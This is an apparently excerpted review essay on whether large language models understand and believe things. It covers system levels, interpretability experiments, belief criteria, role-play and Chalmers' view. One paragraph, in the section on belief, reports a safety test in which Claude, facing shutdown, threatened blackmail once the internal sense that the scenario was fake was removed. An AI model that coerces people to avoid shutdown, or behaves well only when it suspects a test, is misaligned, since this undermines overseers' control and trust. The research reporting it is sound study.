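DreamerV3's engineers built its world model as a separate part, so it is clear which program the model belongs to. People usually use a large language model through a product that can also search the web, keep files and run programs. Anyone who asks whether "GPT-6" or "Claude" thinks must first decide how much of that product the name covers.

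### Four things the question can be about

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which one can ask whether a system understands something.

| Level | What it covers | Machine example | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | a type of system, before anyone trains a particular one | language models in general | human beings as a species |
| Trained system | one network after training, with fixed weights | GPT-3.5 | graduates of a language school |
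| Embedded system | a trained network with resources it can use as it runs | GPT-4 with a person prompting it step by step | graduates with pencil and paper |
| Distributed system | the network and its resources or users, as one unit | GPT-4 and that person together | the scientific community |

An embedded system and a distributed system may have the same parts and differ only in whether one part or the whole is credited with understanding. If a chemist guides a model through a problem, one can ask whether the model understands the chemistry with that help or whether the pair understands it. The levels can also be hard to separate. Some products pass each question to one of several networks, so a single name may cover more than one trained system.

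*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes what a product adds to its network. The network takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The product picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The product can also treat some of the output as a command, such as a database query, carry it out and put the result into the next input. Information can therefore be in the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, in its context (the text it is processing) or in outside stores such as files. If a chatbot uses a name on Friday that someone told it on Monday, the network has not learned the name, and the product has probably retrieved it from a note.

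The choice of level can greatly change a test result. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's newest flagship model on a set of small interactive games. Players must work out each game's rules and goal for themselves, and people can solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models.

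Neither figure measures the network alone, because something else has to pass it the state of the game, carry out its moves and decide how much of the growing record stays in the context. The gap of 37 points suggests how much better the same network does with better notes. It would be a mistake to credit the weights alone with the 99.9%, or to conclude that the network contributed little, since many people who understand long division can't do it without paper.

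"The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a mind can include things outside the head. Otto, a man with a failing memory, writes the address of a museum in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because he always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. By these conditions, a file that a product loads at the start of every conversation plausibly counts as part of the system, but a web page that it consults once probably does not.

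A human helper is a harder case because she may be supplying the understanding. If she is a chemist, one test is to replace her with somebody who knows no chemistry and can only type "go on". If the answers stay as good, the understanding of chemistry came from the model.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz ask what the trained network contains. They take understanding to be seeing connections and distinguish three grades of it. With conceptual understanding, a system connects the different appearances of one thing. With state-of-the-world understanding, it connects different things through facts about them. With principled understanding, it brings many facts under one rule, as the network that learned to add modulo 113 did.

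The main example of a concept comes from a 2024 study at the AI company Anthropic by Adly Templeton and colleagues. A layer of a language model has far fewer artificial neurons than the model has things to represent, so each neuron helps represent many of them. Templeton's team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent a layer's activity using a few active units from a very large set. One unit in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, to mentions of it in several languages and to the phrase "the colored bridge in SF". The unit reached its highest activity only when the input concerned this particular bridge, which suggests that it represented the Golden Gate Bridge rather than bridges or famous landmarks in general.

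The researchers then forced the unit to ten times its normal maximum. Asked about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and it kept returning to the bridge whatever the topic. The unit evidently affects what the model writes, but the test is crude, because it produced a fixation at a level of activity that never occurs in ordinary use. Edits to Othello-GPT's stored board, by contrast, led to moves that fitted the new position. Some critics of sparse autoencoders have used them to obtain units that look meaningful from networks with random weights. The steering result is some reassurance that this unit is not a similar artefact, because a chance pattern would be very unlikely to bring every conversation back to the same bridge.

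For facts, the best-known evidence is a two-step inference that Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported in Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025). The model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and these combined with units for naming a capital to produce "Austin", which the model could also have produced by memorising that the word often follows such a sentence. When the team replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so the model was using both the two facts and a shortcut.

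Mixtures of this kind seem to be common. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate that the answer is near 92 with separate calculations of its last digits. The calculation of the last digit follows a general rule. Knowing only that the answer ends in 5 would be enough here, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare a model's output to the verdict of an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another.

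They also distinguish crystallized understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new principle when faced with a new problem. They cited the ARC puzzles as evidence that language models are weak at fluid understanding. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since undermined that evidence, at least for a network with a harness.

### Internal states that a model can put into words

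*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports evidence that a part of a language model makes information available to all the others, contrary to what the comparison with a committee suggests. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that information becomes available for reasoning and speech once it enters a small workspace that these processes can read.

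People can usually describe what they are consciously thinking about, so the team looked for internal activity that disposes a model to say a particular word, now or later. Let h be the network's activity at one layer and one position in a text, and let h_final be its activity at the last layer, from which it computes the next token. The team measured how a small change in h alters h_final at the same position and at all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

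J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J is averaged over many texts because a pattern may lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Applying J and then the network's usual last step to some activity gives a ranked list of the words that such activity tends to produce. The method is called the Jacobian lens because a matrix of derivatives like J is a Jacobian. The J-space is the activity that a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25 at a time, can account for.

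In one experiment, run mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the team swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

The team also recorded the model's fuller representation of each concept and divided it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The inside part made up only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest at the same strength. When the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the success rate for the rest fell to zero.

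Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some connection between the J-space and speech was bound to appear, because they defined the J-space by its effects on speech. The experiments on reasoning are more informative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the J-space but nowhere in the text. When the team replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, one edit replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four questions, giving Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. Claude therefore uses the same internal state for a country to answer different questions about it.

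Most of the model's processing bypasses the J-space. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the team removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

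The lens detects only concepts that match a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Nobody yet knows what determines which concepts enter the J-space. Anthropic describes the workspace as made almost entirely of words, and suggests that this is because producing words is the only kind of action Claude can take. The evidence for that description is weak, because a method that searches for words would miss images or spatial layouts.

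Gurnee and colleagues were also studying their own company's models. Anthropic invited outside commentaries, and one of them, by Neel Nanda, includes a replication of some of the findings on a model with openly available weights. Another, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two founders of the theory that inspired the study. They mention that Anthropic's report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions, so they were well informed about the work but not wholly independent of it.

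### From representing to believing

To believe that Dallas is in Texas is to treat this as true when reasoning and acting, so a state that stands for Texas is not by itself a belief. The difference matters because many philosophers think that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that knowledge requires belief. Chen and colleagues note that representations that are not beliefs could instead play the same role in understanding, so showing that a model has no beliefs would not settle whether it understands.

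In "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out four conditions for counting an internal state as something like a belief. One candidate might be a state from which a probe appears to read a model's confidence that a sentence is true.

- **Accuracy:** its readings should mostly be right about matters that the model has had a chance to learn.
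- **Coherence:** if it reads 0.9 for "Austin is the capital of Texas", it should read about 0.1 for the same sentence with "not" added.
- **Uniformity:** the same probe should work for chemistry as well as for cities.
- **Use:** changing the state should change what the model goes on to do.

All four tests can be met to different degrees. The same two philosophers had earlier tested probes trained to tell true sentences from false ones, and found that they did badly on sentences containing "not", so the probes must have been detecting something other than truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success in 2023. They found patterns that carried over between subjects, and changing those patterns could make a model treat a false statement as true. A single state that passed all four tests across many subjects would be good evidence of belief, while repeated failures like the one with "not"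 would be good evidence against it.

One of Anthropic's safety tests bears on the condition of use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. This gave it an opportunity for blackmail, but this model never attempted it. Before it had written anything, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed these and related patterns, it threatened blackmail some of the time. The state was correct and affected what the model did without being mentioned, which is how a belief that the situation was staged would work. However, removing several patterns at once could have disturbed something else, and the test doesn't show that the state cohered with the model's other states.

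### The case for belief

In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they act on beliefs and desires. They argue that the models do have internal representations by the standards of several philosophical theories, and that familiar objections, such as the models' lack of senses, do not refute this. On the second question they found the evidence inconclusive, because it does not establish that the models' choices stay stable when the situation changes in ways that should not matter. They would answer yes if an agent pursued the same goals across many unrelated tasks and gave them up only for good reasons, and no if its choices changed with every rewording.

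Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in "Going Whole Hog" (2025). They argue that we should start with what language models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and not with the details of their computations. Answering a question normally involves understanding it and knowing the answer, and knowing involves believing, so they conclude that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They think the objection that the network "only predicts tokens" is no stronger than the objection that a brain only fires neurons.

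Block's table of conversations is a difficulty for Cappelen and Dever, since it answers questions too. They can reply that nobody will ever meet such a machine, but they would then be assuming something about how real systems work inside. Freire and colleagues object that people attributed understanding even to ELIZA, and that a more fluent system might only make the same illusion harder to dispel. They add that models can become less accurate over long conversations. Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on abilities that normally go together, so evidence that a system can have some of them without the others would count against it. One example would be a model that regularly stated one thing and acted on the opposite, with no sign of deceit.

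### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) that a chatbot is best thought of as playing a part. Its training text contains many kinds of speaker, and it continues a conversation as a certain kind of speaker would. In one of their examples, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, telling it to think of an object and then asking yes-or-no questions. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The chatbot apparently had not settled on any object, whereas a person who had thought of a lamp would have believed from the start that the answer was a lamp.

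The experiment with the sport does not answer this, because the team read the J-space just before the model named its choice. A better test would look for the object while the model was answering the first question, swap it for another, and check whether the later answers changed to match. The workspace study includes a similar result, in which the commitment lasts for one line. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, the rhyme word is already in the J-space at the start of the line, and replacing it changes the whole line.

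The study also found that when Claude plays another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear in its J-space at the start of each turn. Further training after text prediction seems to have made one character the default. A supporter of the role-play view can accept this and reply that an actor may have a usual part. The view would be hard to defend if the default character's factual commitments persisted while the model played other characters. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther had to book a real flight and still planned a route that assumed a round earth. The best explanation would be that something in the system took the earth to be round throughout.

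### What a user is talking to

In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), Chalmers considers what has the beliefs in a language model system, if anything does. The weights are a poor candidate because millions of users share them, and one user may be asking the model to defend a claim that another is asking it to attack. The hardware is also a poor candidate because a company may handle successive messages from the same conversation on different machines and use each machine for many conversations. Chalmers favours something that lasts as long as the conversation and is held together by the record that each new reply builds on. He avoids the dispute over real belief by speaking of quasi-beliefs, which a system has if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer.

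His answer fits some states better than others. The fact that a user is named Maria may be recorded only in one conversation, and that state is lost when the conversation ends. The capital of Texas is stored in the weights, which every conversation uses. One could test where a given commitment belongs by giving the record of a conversation to a different network. Commitments that the new network took up from the record would belong to the conversation, and those that changed would belong to the old weights. Products that keep notes about a user between conversations make it less clear where a conversation ends, and make the embedded system a more plausible owner of some beliefs.

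### The case against belief

Freire and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that there is no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. They grant that the intentional stance helps predict what a chess program will do, but it leaves open what the program is really like. They also discuss the cognitive scientists Goddu and colleagues, who hold that language models "don't know anything" in the human sense, and others who credit them only with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections useful for prediction.

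The review argues that a network may not use all the information that can be read from it. This is right about probes, but the argument is weaker against the experiments with Dallas and the spider, in which edits changed the answers as predicted. The review also argues that people acquire beliefs by acting, taking part in social life and trying to find out what is true, whereas a language model acquires its states by predicting text. This describes the first stage of training fairly, but it fits less well when a system writes a program, runs it, sees it fail and revises its view of the cause. Freire and colleagues count self-generated goals and participation in joint activity among the things relevant to stronger claims, so evidence of these should make them more open to such claims.

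Lin takes a position between the two camps. He holds that competence at a task does not imply agency and that a fluent style is not evidence of beliefs or desires, but he also thinks "mere parroting" poorly describes systems that can do so much. He advises naming the task, saying how reliably the system does it, and noticing which kind of agency one is assuming. This is sensible advice for anyone who writes about such systems, although it postpones the question of whether they have beliefs.

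The evidence from interventions suggests that some large language models have beliefs in a limited sense. Some of their internal states do much of what beliefs do, since they are about something, are usually accurate and guide what the model does next. The case is stronger for plain facts, such as where Dallas is, than for opinions and values, which can easily change when the prompt is reworded.

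### Uneven performance and the effect of wording

Language models can define a rhyme scheme and then misapply it. Because they combine such failures with impressive successes, it is hard to infer much from a single test. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes an early example in which BERT, a 2018 model, almost matched people at choosing which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

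A failed test can also mislead us about what a model understands. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews tests of whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. In one, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, falsely believes that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 got such problems right, but it often failed when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. He took this as a reason to doubt that models grasp belief at all. Later researchers found that many of the mistakes disappeared if the text spelled out that one can see through a transparent bag, so the models may have misunderstood the bag rather than the person's belief. More capable models have replaced GPT-3.5, but researchers still have to vary a problem in several ways to find out which part of it a system has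 misunderstood.

Models are also less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as one about apples and institutions, than a valid argument of the same form about apples and fruit. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers found a mechanism inside the network that handles the logical form correctly, but that other mechanisms, which respond to whether the content is plausible, can outweigh it. So the network has some grasp of validity, but it doesn't judge arguments reliably.

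People are swayed by plausible content too, and by wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the programme whose outcome was certain, but only 22% did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. We still credit people with beliefs about life and death despite this inconsistency. How someone reacts to seeing the two answers side by side matters more, and many people will notice the conflict and try to resolve it.

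One could test a language model in the same way, by showing it two conflicting answers and checking whether its revised view survives further rewording. A model that agrees with whichever version it saw last has no settled view. Even a model that passes will keep the correction only as long as it stays in the context or in a file, since the weights do not change. Retaining a correction is therefore another thing that the embedded system can do and the bare network can't.

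*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk, proposes that the successes and failures of current models follow a pattern unlike that of any natural intelligence, and that the differences may reveal features of human thought that are essential to what "concept" means. If so, the word may fit the Golden Gate unit in some respects and not in others, and further tests designed for people will not settle whether it applies.

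### The six questions

1. The bare network receives text, and often images, that others have prepared. It envisages what they describe, as when it arrives at Texas from a sentence that mentions only Dallas. With tools, the system also observes, because it can run a program or make a move in a game and receive the actual result.

2. Both hold models. The network's states for countries and animals stand for selected features of those things, and tools add notes and files that Berrisford would count as models too.

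3. The bare network uses its models to choose its next word, and the swaps between spider and ant show that they guide it. With tools, the words can become actions whose results affect the next step, so the model guides more than a reply.

4. The bare network's errors depend on a standard that its training set, and once training is over it has no means of discovering them. A system with tools can find out that its program crashes or its move fails, whatever anybody thinks of it. As with DreamerV3, people usually supply the goal, but they do not decide whether the attempt works. The correction is lost unless something stores it.

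5. The network copes with a huge range of new questions, although a change of wording can bring a failure. Tools and better notes extend the range, as the difference between Astra's two scores shows, and they also give the system a chance to check its answers.

6. If understanding needs experience, neither version has a good claim to it at present. Chalmers has named the lack of anything like a global workspace as one obstacle to consciousness in language models, so the discovery of the J-space may remove part of that obstacle. Anthropic accepts that it does not show whether Claude feels anything. Adding a search engine or a file store does not seem to bring the network any closer to feeling something.
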